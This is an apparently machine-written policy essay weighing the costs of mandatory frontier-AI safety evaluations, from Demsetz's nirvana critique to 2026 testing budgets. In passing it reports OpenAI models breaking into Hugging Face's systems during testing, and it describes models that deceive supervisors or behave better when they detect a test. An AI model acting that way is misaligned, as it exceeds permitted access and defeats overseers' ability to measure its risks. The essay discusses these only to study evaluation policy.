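# What mandatory AI safety evaluations cost, and whether proposals for them count it

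## The free-lunch fallacy and what a required evaluation is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, its developer usually runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Testers might check whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network on its own. Developers began running evaluations voluntarily. Several governments now require them or are considering doing so, and the strictest proposals would forbid a company to release a frontier model until an authority or a licensed private body had cleared it.

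Required evaluations have several costs. Somebody has to design and run them, they can delay a useful model by months, and the people who do the testing could often have been doing other safety research. A required test can also become a formality. These costs don't settle whether governments should require evaluations, because releasing a dangerous model has costs too. But it is fair to ask whether a proposal includes the costs of the remedy it recommends. The economist Harold Demsetz gave the best-known statement of what goes wrong when such costs are left out, in a dispute about who should pay for inventions.

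### Arrow on invention, and Demsetz's reply

Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that perfect competition falls well short of making the best use of society's resources for invention. Research is risky, and the information it produces is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its worth before seeing it and already have it for free afterwards. Since any number of people can use the same discovery, any price above the cost of passing it on leaves some of them without it.

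Arrow's treatment of risk drew the free-lunch charge. He imagined an economy with markets in what he called commodity-options, contracts under which a seller delivers a quantity of wheat if the rains are good and nothing if they fail. With such a contract for every contingency, firms could sell any risk they did not want to carry, and competition would allocate risk as efficiently as it allocates goods. Real economies lack these markets. Insurance and company shares let firms transfer some risks, but insurance can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. The owner of an insured warehouse, for example, has less reason to prevent fires. Arrow concluded that free enterprise would underinvest in invention, and that the best allocation would need the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, to finance research.

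Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, replied that the conclusion did not follow. He was willing to grant that markets fall short of the ideal, but denied that this shows whether something else would do better. He called Arrow's procedure the nirvana approach. Its users compare an existing arrangement with an ideal and, finding a difference, infer that the existing one is inefficient. Demsetz recommended a comparative institution approach, in which the choice is "between alternative real institutional arrangements" (the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the passage in full). This approach still uses the ideal as a yardstick, but it compares all workable arrangements, including the present one, and picks whichever seems likely to fall least short.

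Demsetz thought the nirvana approach prone to three fallacies, and he found each of them in a particular passage of Arrow's paper.

The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to assume that an alternative must work well because the present arrangement works badly. Demsetz saw this fallacy in Arrow's sentence about government finance. He objected that studying private enterprise alone cannot show whether public money would do better. In the 2019 speech *Alligators in Nirvana*, Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, retells an illustration from the economist George Stigler, in which the judge of an opera competition hears the first singer make some mistakes and awards the prize to the second without listening to her.

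Demsetz aimed the charge of a free-lunch fallacy at Arrow's claim that when firms cannot shed risk, their unwillingness to bear it leads to a "non optimal" use of resources. Demsetz replied that if running a market in commodity options costs more than people would gain by shifting their risks, nobody would run one, and to call that outcome inefficient "is to deny that scarcity is relevant to optimality" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, 2023). In another paper from the same year as his critique of Arrow, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), Demsetz made the more general point that removing every imperfection is efficient only if removing them costs nothing.

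The word "suppose" matters because Demsetz showed only that Arrow had not ruled out the cost exceeding the gain, not that it did. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, is less careful. It calls the missing markets "a market success", which requires the comparison Demsetz had accused Arrow of skipping.

The "people could be different" fallacy is to call an arrangement inefficient because real people, with their fears and temptations, behave worse under it than imaginary people would. Demsetz was criticizing Arrow's observation that insurance weakens incentives and that risk-shifting therefore stays incomplete. He answered that moral hazard is one of the costs of supplying insurance, much like the cost of employees who shirk when unsupervised. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.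 He applied the same reasoning to officials. Peirce reports him arguing that a government consists of people who are probably about as averse to risk as their fellow citizens and more averse to political risk.

Demsetz was somewhat hard on Arrow. Arrow said openly that he was judging free enterprise to underinvest "as compared with an ideal". He also used the last pages of his paper to discuss problems with the public alternative: how officials would decide what to spend, how they would keep contractors efficient while reimbursing their costs, and whether governments avoid the riskiest research, as the economist Charles Hitch had argued. Hazlett therefore overstates the case in *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"* when he describes Arrow as assuming a "zero-cost policy remedy". Demsetz's subtler objection still stands. The Fraser Institute notes that he acknowledged those last pages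 but objected that Arrow did not reconsider his verdict on the market in light of the difficulties they describe. A policy paper with a paragraph on "burdens" near the end can make the same mistake if it mentions costs but doesn't weigh them in reaching its conclusion.

### From insurance to AI

Demsetz's free-lunch charge was about the cost of shifting risk from one party to another, so applying it to AI safety evaluations extends it. Hazlett has similarly applied it to proposals to break up large technology companies, and Peirce to financial rules. In one of Peirce's examples, which is close to the case of AI evaluations, some small American companies had to pay an outside auditor to vouch for their internal controls. She suggests that an investor in a young biotechnology firm might prefer that the firm spend the money on another scientist, and might knowingly accept the risk of going without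 the audit.

Part of the original argument applies less well to AI evaluations, though. The people who would have paid for a market in commodity-options would also have been the ones to gain from it, so its absence is at least some evidence that it was not worth having. But a developer that skips an evaluation saves the whole expense, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers, so its decision is poor evidence about whether the evaluation was worth running. Peirce's investor, by contrast, bears her own risk. The demand for a comparison still applies, and it leads to six questions for anyone who proposes a required evaluation.

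1. **Who exactly carries it out?** "The government" is too vague an answer. A named agency with a known staff and budget will do, and so will a type of private auditor that already exists or that somebody has a plan to create.
2. **What does running it cost?** The bill includes money, skilled labour, computing time and secure access to the model, for the developer as well as the tester.
3. **What does it delay?** The benefit lost because a model arrives later than it would have is the delay cost. It falls largely on users who never learn that they bore it.
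4. **What work does it displace?** Testing uses people and computers that have an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of them. Where that other use was safety research, the research left undone is displaced safety effort.
5. **How will people behave under it?** Developers may train models to pass, auditors may want their clients to hire them again, and officials may fear one scandal more than a hundred quiet delays. Compliance drift is the tendency of a required test to become a way of satisfying the rule and stop being a way of finding danger.
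6. **Has anyone costed the alternative the same way?** The usual alternative is to leave testing to the developers, who have costs and temptations of their own.

Adding up these costs risks counting the same thing twice. A researcher's salary is already part of the cost of running the test, so if the research she would otherwise have done was worth more than her salary, only the excess is a further loss. Likewise, a test that runs while engineers are still preparing the launch does not delay it.

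The checklist is a test of the argument for a rule, not of the rule itself. A proposer may answer all six questions and show that the rule is a poor bargain, or leave four blank and still be right about the policy. A gap in the argument is a reason to investigate. The answers need not be exact figures. A proposer can give a range, or admit that nobody knows and give some account of how much it would matter. Demsetz was similarly careful about what he had shown. He wrote of arrangements that might handle risk better than the market, "There may well be such an arrangement, but Arrow has not demonstrated it" (quoted in Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions*, 2015).

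### Whether a list of costs can block any reform

A determined opponent can always name another cost. Guido Calabresi's *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991) considers what follows if every obstacle to change counts as one. It extends the work of Ronald Coase, the economist who insisted that making deals is itself costly, and on whose ideas Demsetz built. Economists call a situation Pareto optimal when no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. If ignorance and the difficulty of getting people to agree count as genuine costs, along with every other obstacle, then any change that helped somebody and hurt nobody would already have happened, so whatever exists is efficient. Calabresi concluded that the criterion is of no general use as a guide to policy. He added that meeting it does not make the present state of affairs desirable.

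The same reasoning would rule out any AI law. If the political difficulty of passing a law counts as one of its costs, then the absence of a law proves that no law is worth having. That conclusion would reverse as soon as the legislature passed one.

Schlag (2023) makes a related complaint about the Chicago school of transaction cost analysis. Its members, he argues, have no theory for telling the costs of transacting from the ordinary costs of production, and so cannot say when it is efficient to economise on transactions. He is criticising the school, and the 1969 article only by association, but the same difficulty arises with frontier models. A month of testing could be seen as a friction that holds up a finished product, or as a step in making the product fit to release. People who see it as friction will want to remove it, while people who see it as production will ask whether it is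 worth its cost. For the checklist, the label matters little as long as the month is counted once and somebody asks what the testing achieved.

Counting such costs honestly does not prove that the market is efficient, either. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1988), in *Pareto Inefficiency of Market Economies*, treated the costs of information as being as real as the costs of production, and asked whether a feasible government measure could still leave everyone better off. In one of their models, employers pay more than the going rate because better-paid workers produce more, so some people who want those jobs cannot get them. A firm deciding whether to hire ignores what the job would be worth to the unemployed person who got it. Firms therefore hire too few people, and in the simplest version a small wage subsidy would help. But Greenwald and Stiglitz said explicitly that they were not asking whether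 governments actually intervene in this beneficial way, which is the question Demsetz cared about most. Economists have not settled the theoretical point either. Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1994), in *Information and economic efficiency*, describe two sets of papers that reach opposite answers for markets with moral hazard and similar problems, and explain how their assumptions differ. Pure theory therefore gives only weak support to either side in an argument about evaluations.

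Defenders of the status quo have to answer the same six questions, and this is the practical reply to the charge of obstruction. Leaving evaluations to developers is also an arrangement that particular people carry out, most of them employees of the firm that wants to sell the model. It has running costs, it can displace other work (such as research, when engineers have to clean up after a bad release), and those involved respond to its incentives, including pressure from a rival's launch date. A critic who compares a future regulator, with all its failings listed, to developers who test thoroughly out of conscience commits the "people could be different" fallacy in favour of the market.

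Peirce, who opposes heavy regulation, accepts most of this. She wants an analysis to name the problem, set a baseline, and honestly assess the costs and benefits of each reasonable solution, and she accepts that the best choice will sometimes be a government one. She also puts the burden of proof on the regulator, an idea she takes from the political theorist Anthony de Jasay, who began from a presumption of liberty. Demsetz's definition of the comparison doesn't include that presumption, and a reader can accept the checklist without it.

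Demsetz thought some reforms were better supported than others. He said that abolishing a legal monopoly would probably increase wealth, because a government can do it and because the competition that follows "operates in fairly predictable ways", as Farmer Hayek quotes him. He considered it much more speculative to replace markets with public bodies whose conduct nobody could yet predict. By that standard, a proposal is stronger if an agency has already done similar work, and there is little history of anyone regulating frontier models. The lack of history also weakens confident forecasts of failure.

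### What a law can require

The answers to the six questions depend heavily on the kind of evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as laboratory troubleshooting problems or a simulated network to break into, and score the results. They have to work hard to get its best performance, giving it tools and repeated attempts, because a dangerous model can look harmless if they put in too little effort. Success shows that the model has the ability, but testers can't conclude from a failure that it doesn't, since they may not have found the right approach.

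A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The testers might have it work as an agent in a simulated company, give it an opportunity to deceive its supervisor, and see whether it does. However, the model may detect the simulation and behave better than it would in real use.

Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model: its training to refuse certain requests, the filters that screen its answers, and the monitoring of accounts. Testers try to get past these protections and record how much effort it takes, so the result is limited by their skill and patience. If a capability evaluation reveals a dangerous skill, the developer may still have a case for release, but that case will rest on the safeguards. A statute that requires only capability evaluations would omit the test that matters most for such a model.

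Legal duties differ as much as tests do. Under a duty to report, a developer tells an authority or the public what it tested and what it found, and mostly chooses the tests itself. This costs little and causes little delay, but it is only as reliable as the developer's reports. Under a duty to undergo testing without a veto, the developer must give outside evaluators access before release but may release the model whatever they find. Bad results can still put pressure on the developer through publicity or the courts, or lead it to reconsider. Under an approval gate, the developer may not release the model until the authority or a licensed body clears it, as with a new medicine.

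A duty without a veto differs from a gate in practice when the evaluators are slow. If the law gives them thirty days and no veto, the developer waits thirty days. Under a gate, the developer must wait for approval, so a backlog at the agency delays every model in the queue, including the harmless ones. The distinction can blur, however, because a regulator that can pull a model from the market after release has something close to a veto, and a cautious developer may wait for informal approval that the law doesn't require.

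Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. In the United States, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

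### The cost of testing and the cost of acting on the result

"The cost of evaluations" can refer to the cost of testing a model or the cost of acting on the result. Testing requires staff, computing, secure access and days of waiting for a score. Acting on the result can mean retraining the model, adding filters that also turn away honest users, restricting its sale or shelving it. A developer that only has to report its results can pay for the test and then do nothing, but if the test is a gate that the model must pass before the developer can proceed, failing it makes the further costs unavoidable.

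A little arithmetic separates them. Compare releasing a model untested with testing it and holding it back if it fails. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous model gets out, *D* the cost of holding a model back, and *C* the cost of the test. Let *s* be the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of harmless models that it fails by mistake. The expected gain from testing is then

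*p* × *s* × (*H* − *D*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D* − *C*

In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes $1 billion of harm. Holding a model back costs $20 million. The test costs $1 million, catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. On average, per model tested, catching dangerous models saves $7.84 million after the cost of holding them back, and false alarms cost $1.98 million. Subtracting the cost of the test leaves a gain of $4.86 million. If the test wrongly failed 40% of harmless models instead, false alarms would cost $7.92 million and the gain would become a loss of $1.08 million, even though the test would still cost $1 million.

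Reporting only *C* therefore leaves out what may be the larger part of the cost. The opposite error is to attribute the cost of every delay to the evaluation. When the test has caught a real danger, *D* is incurred to avoid *H*, so an account that includes *D* must also include *H*.

The formula also clarifies informational value, which is how much users learn from an evaluation about the risk it is meant to assess. If a test fails dangerous and harmless models at the same rate, so that *s* equals *f*, the gain shrinks to *s* × (*p* × *H* − *D*) − *C*. That can be positive only if the expected harm from an untested model exceeds the cost of holding it back, in which case the regulator could hold the model back without paying for a test. If the test has decayed so far that every model passes, *s* and *f* are both zero, and the gain is minus *C*. The loss is greater than *C* if the people who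 rely on the pass mark take fewer precautions of their own.

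## The case for requiring evaluations, and what they cost to run

Supporters of a mandate begin with the harm that a dangerous model would do to people other than its developer. Economists call this an externality, and it can make testing a loss for the developer even when it benefits everyone taken together. In the earlier invented example, testing one model was worth $4.86 million on average to everyone taken together. Suppose the developer bears all the costs of testing and holding back the model, but expects to bear only a tenth of the billion-dollar harm, through lawsuits and lost business. For the developer alone, the formula for the gain from testing then gives an average loss of $2.34 million. The developer would gain from testing only if it expected to bear more than about 39% of the harm.

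Competition would distort the decision even if courts made developers pay for every injury. A developer that holds back a model loses customers to its rivals, but society loses less than the developer does, because those customers get a similar product from somebody else. If holding back a model costs the developer $70 million instead of $20 million, testing leaves it $490,000 worse off on average, even when it bears the full harm. So a company may release a model that it knows needs more testing, because it expects that its rivals won't wait. A rule that makes all of them wait removes most of that penalty, which no company can do alone. The rule removes less of it when a rival is in a country where the rule doesn't apply.

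Testing in the United States is also largely voluntary. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton (2026) objects that AI companies "can walk away at any time" from reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The government can also change the terms. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities by the time it announced agreements in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release.

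Private testers depend even more on companies' goodwill. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, blamed these problems on the companies' freedom to refuse access: "you have to stay on their good side." Testers aren't neutral, since they would benefit from a mandate, but a legal right of access would address the problem they describe. That right need not include the power to block releases.

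Sexton wants that power as well. He compares frontier models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and would keep a model that fails its review off the market. He also argues that the US government already interferes with releases, as it did when it suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, so the real alternative to a statutory review is improvised intervention and the uncertainty it brings. Demsetz might have recognized this argument, since it compares two real arrangements. It would be more convincing if Sexton explained why a government with a statutory review would stop improvising.

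### Aircraft as a model for AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues for mandatory evaluations in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He had previously supported only transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and a law passed then might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at attacking computer systems, settled whether the risks are real.

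He now wants regulators to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing, covering four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas. Anthropic can afford such testing more easily than a smaller competitor could, which is a reason to discount his support somewhat but not to dismiss his argument.

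The comparison with aircraft is fair as far as outside scrutiny goes. Brundage et al. (2026) conclude that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. But an aircraft certifier can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces the wing will meet in flight, and nobody can yet test a model's tendency to deceive so definitively. Supporters of mandatory audits answer that aviation regulators also began without a mature science, and that the standards created the demand for one. That may be right, but it also means that tests in the first years of a mandate would be weaker than the word "certification" suggests. The costs and benefits of those early tests need counting first.

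A rule that applies at release can also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes testing before release as probably necessary but insufficient, and calls for earlier tests and better security throughout development. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models for safety, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, responded that release to the public was "no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. The cost of an evaluation therefore has to include a secure place to run it, and some risk remains even then.

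### Where the $235,000 figure comes from

Supporters often say that testing costs too little to matter. Claudia Wilson (2024) wrote in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that a developer could run a high-quality set of pre-deployment evaluations for around $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent training its Gemini model, or 0.3% of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. She concluded from this that testing would be unlikely to slow innovation.

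Wilson doesn't itemize the $235,000 or give a separate price for any of the three kinds of test her article mentions: attempts by experts to misuse the model, studies of how much it helps people with a dangerous task, and automated question sets. She calls the calculation "back-of-the-napkin math" and argues that her conclusion would hold even if the figure were off by a significant factor. She was an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, a group that favoured mandatory testing. Two weeks earlier, the group had published *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), which put the cost at less than 0.5% of upfront training costs. Half a percent of Gemini's training bill is $955,000, about four times her figure.

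IFP, a Washington think tank, assumed in a May 2026 estimate that one technical employee at CAISI would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the $235,000 would pay for one person for about eight months, with nothing left for computing.

A later estimate is much larger in dollars but still small as a percentage of training costs. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander (2025) guessed that METR and Apollo Research had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work at its own salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about 0.1%. People he asked who worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs instead.

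One percent of Alexander's training estimate is $250 million to $750 million, at least a thousand times Wilson's figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wilson's covers one set of tests and Alexander's final figure includes delay. Both writers could still call these sums cheap because training costs had risen so fast that almost any amount of testing looked small by comparison.

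### What testing costs in 2026

The best public price data is for tests of agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects many of these prices. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that compares agents on standard tasks in coding, science and customer service, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tasks. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce twenty machine learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Of that, $8,000 pays for the agent's output, and most of the rest pays for another model to grade that output.

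Those prices cover a single run, and agents' results vary from run to run. In one customer service test, agents that succeeded 60% of the time on a single run succeeded in all eight of eight runs only 25% of the time. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. Testers can save much less computing on agent evaluations than on older question-and-answer tests, where they could drop enough questions to cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. The best comparable saving for agents is a factor of two to three and a half.

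These costs are consistent with Wilson's figure of $235,000. The leaderboard's eight repetitions average about $36,000 per model across nine models, which is well below it. But these tests of general ability don't show whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, or how long its safeguards hold out against an expert. Tests for such dangers have additional requirements.

One cost of evaluations is new test material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Wilson's whole budget would buy two to four of them. One AI company told Canal not to bother,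 because its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. That would be cheaper, but it is alarming that a model could do it.

Safety evaluations also need to test for dangerous abilities that are expensive to use now but may soon be cheap. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier (2025) pointed out that recent models do better with more computing, while the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. A dangerous task that takes $1,000 of computing today may cost between about $1 and $111 a year later. A tester who spends at most $10 per attempt will miss an ability that many people will soon be able to afford. Cottier estimated that thorough capability evaluations cost millions of dollars a year.

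Some of the spending on evaluations never appears in the evaluator's accounts. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free computing credits for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. That was an inquiry into an incident, not a routine test before release, and the figure excludes the investigators' time. METR says on its website that it accepts no money from AI companies but does use "significant free tokens". An estimate of a mandate's cost based on METR's budget will therefore be too low. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, but they use computers that could have done other work, and a testing body without free credits would have to pay for computing.

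### Experts and volunteers

Evaluations also require skilled labor, though some of that work can be reused across models. RE-Bench, METR's test of whether agents can do AI research, compares them with human experts. METR collected 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours of work. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year, or roughly $175 an hour, 568 hours would cost about $100,000. METR can use the same human results for many models, so this is a cost of building the test and not of each evaluation. The same goes for writing tasks and setting up a secure laboratory. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to misuse a model or defeat its safeguards, offers less of a saving because the specialists have to start again whenever the model or its safeguards change.

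Studies with human participants, often called uplift studies, have to start over too. Researchers give one group access to the model and another group only ordinary sources, then compare how well they perform a task that stands in for a dangerous one. In a hypothetical study, 10% of participants would succeed without the model and 20% with it. A standard formula shows that researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Paying each participant $500 would cost $200,000, leaving only $35,000 of Wilson's $235,000 for a laboratory, supervisors, safety precautions and the other tests on her list.

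Together, these prices suggest that a serious evaluation of one frontier model in 2026 costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. This is an estimate, because the prices cover different tests and none is a developer's full bill. Even $5 million would be 0.02% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. Wilson's dollar figure now looks too low for a thorough evaluation, but she was right that the direct cost is tiny compared with the cost of training.

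### The public bill

A mandate also needs a public body that can run the tests or check those who do. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. According to IFP, Congress appropriated $10 million of it, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a person, the entire sum would pay for about 43 technical staff and leave nothing for computing. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027.

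IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic tests and write baseline standards, or $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running them and monitoring the field. Much of the rest would go to support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. If CAISI tested twenty models a year, the $13.7 million would come to $685,000 a model, though some of it would pay for other work, such as studying AI use abroad.

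The estimate for developing tests may be optimistic. IFP assumes that a set of tests can last "for many years before needing major updates", so the staff who built it can move on to running it. But the testers who spoke to Axios two months later said that leading models were scoring so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguished them, and that Cisco had built a new test because the existing ones couldn't measure its models. If tests become outdated within a year or two, the expense of building them will be ongoing.

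Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year, citing the America First Policy Institute and an early draft of a bill in Congress. He asks for the same minimum whether CAISI reviews models itself or private auditors do it, although the two arrangements would give CAISI quite different amounts of work. IFP priced a list of tasks under a mostly voluntary system. So neither figure estimates the cost of a mandatory approval system, which would have to meet deadlines, answer appeals and examine every model that qualifies. The sums are a trivial share of the federal budget. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match, as a share of government spending, what Britain spends on its own AI testing institute. Staff may be harder to find than money. IFP warns that CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers above the normal civil service ceiling to compete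 with industry.

### The European figures

Two European estimates seem to contradict the claim that compliance is cheap. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, and could add up to 17% to development costs. Both estimates come from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consulting firms wrote for the European Commission, which published it in April 2021 (DataGuidance, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*).

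Benjamin Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, wrote that a typical small or mid-sized firm using a high-risk AI system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS (2021) objected that its study contained different numbers. A firm might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (documented procedures for checking its own work) and another €71,400 a year to maintain it. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, presumably the source of the €400,000 figure. CEPS added that only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount, and that the cost falls for later products.

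Mueller and the Commission continued to disagree about whether to count the cost of quality management systems. Commission staff said that counting it would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place, while Mueller defended including it, according to WIRED's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). An EU official called his claim false in a reply to Tech Monitor. Both sides had a point. A cost that a firm would have paid anyway is not a cost of the law, but a start-up without a quality management system would have to build one.

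Both figures remained in use after the dispute. Marino and Lane (2026) cite them in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, where the €400,000 is now credited to a 2024 publication and limited to "some types of AI systems". Industry has newer, higher estimates. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, in The Parliament Magazine, puts the cost for a company of 50 people with a high-risk product at €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

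All these estimates are for high-risk systems, which the AI Act defines by their use, such as screening job applicants or controlling machinery. The firm responsible may be small and may have bought its model from somebody else. Its duties concern data, record-keeping, human oversight and quality control. A frontier developer's evaluations test whether a general-purpose model could help with a biological attack or escape its operators' control, and the AI Act deals with such models under separate rules. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the cost of an uplift study from the cost of a quality management system.

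Percentages carry over even less well, because the cost of documentation and testing doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips a developer buys. Seventeen percent of Gemini's $191 million would be over $32 million, nearly 140 times Wilson's estimate, and 17% of a $25 billion training run would be more than $4 billion. No test that anyone has proposed costs that much.

### What a ratio leaves out

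Wilson's ratio has the same weakness in the opposite direction. It can show that a developer can afford testing, but not that testing won't slow the developer down, because time and money are different constraints. A six-week test that costs $235,000 may delay a model more than a weekend test that costs $5 million. The outside testers in Axios' account needed longer access and higher usage limits, and more money would not have given them either.

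The people who do the testing also have to work with the rest of the company. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, argues that his 1% estimate would hold only if a company could keep evaluation separate from its other work. For example, about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department. The author thinks they strain the business by far more than 2.5%, because other employees wait for their answers and change plans in response. The author hasn't measured this strain and grants that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify it. Still, the people at AI companies whom Alexander consulted made a similar point when they raised his estimate tenfold.

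A cost ratio also leaves out benefits. Wilson argues that testing could increase trust in AI and so encourage businesses to use it, much as people fly because they expect aircraft to be safe. If she is right, developers would recover some of the expense through higher sales. But they would then already have a commercial reason to test, so the argument supports a mandate only where customers can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one. That is quite possible, since few customers could judge an evaluation report.

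She also argues that an imperfect view of the risk is better than none. Whether that's true depends on how well the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones, which its price doesn't show. In the earlier example, a test that wrongly failed 40% of harmless models would lose $80,000 per model even if it were free to run. If it wrongly failed only 10%, it would still be worth running at $5 million, more than twenty times Wilson's price.

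## The case against government approval before release

Most serious opponents of an approval gate favor testing frontier models but object to giving the government a veto over their release. The dispute intensified in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must be. In one of the fullest replies, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro (2026) accepted that frontier models raise legitimate worries about cybersecurity but thought requiring permission was the wrong response.

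### Drugs and speech

Castro argues that a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing than to a pill. He says American law generally lets people publish without permission and punishes fraud, defamation or incitement afterwards, and concludes that the government should not require permission to release a model either. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, goes further in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, writing that drug-style approval of tools that generate speech sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before saying something.

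Being software doesn't exempt a product from approval, though. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, FAA engineers and test pilots tested its flight control system in the air, including the MCAS program. The strength of the speech objection depends on what the software does. A model writing an essay resembles a publisher, but a model breaking into another company's network, as OpenAI's models did in July, does not. The objection is strong against an approval process that examines a model's opinions, and much weaker against one that tests only whether the model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

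Punishment afterwards also works best when the wrongdoer can pay for the injury. A libel victim can sue, but the damage from an engineered epidemic would exceed what any developer owns. Castro's comparison with publishing relies on AI developers being liable for harm, but he doesn't propose a liability rule for them.

He and Chilson have a stronger argument about drugs. Chilson points out that companies test a pill for a particular use, while a model has endless uses. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, also think that drug-style approval, "simplistically applied", would suit frontier models badly, because the regulated product is hard to define and the harms are too uncertain for anyone to put reliable odds on them. These are good reasons not to demand proof that a model is safe, which nobody could supply for every use. They are weaker objections to Amodei's proposal, which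 would test for four named dangers, although the worst danger might be one that it doesn't name.

### Is five to nine years the right comparison?

Castro argues that developers release new models every few months and federal agencies work more slowly, so a review would introduce delays that discourage experimentation. As an example, he says the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft.

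The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* does say that certifying a new type of aircraft can take that long, and that an amended version of an existing type usually takes three to five years. Certification of the 737 MAX, an amended version, ran from January 2012 to March 2017. But those years include the aircraft's development, not just the FAA's review of a finished product. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases, which begin with a briefing about a proposed aircraft, before anyone has settled which rules the design must meet. They continue while the manufacturer builds and flies prototypes, fixes problems and prepares the factory. If regulators timed the approval of AI models in the same way, they would start counting before training began.

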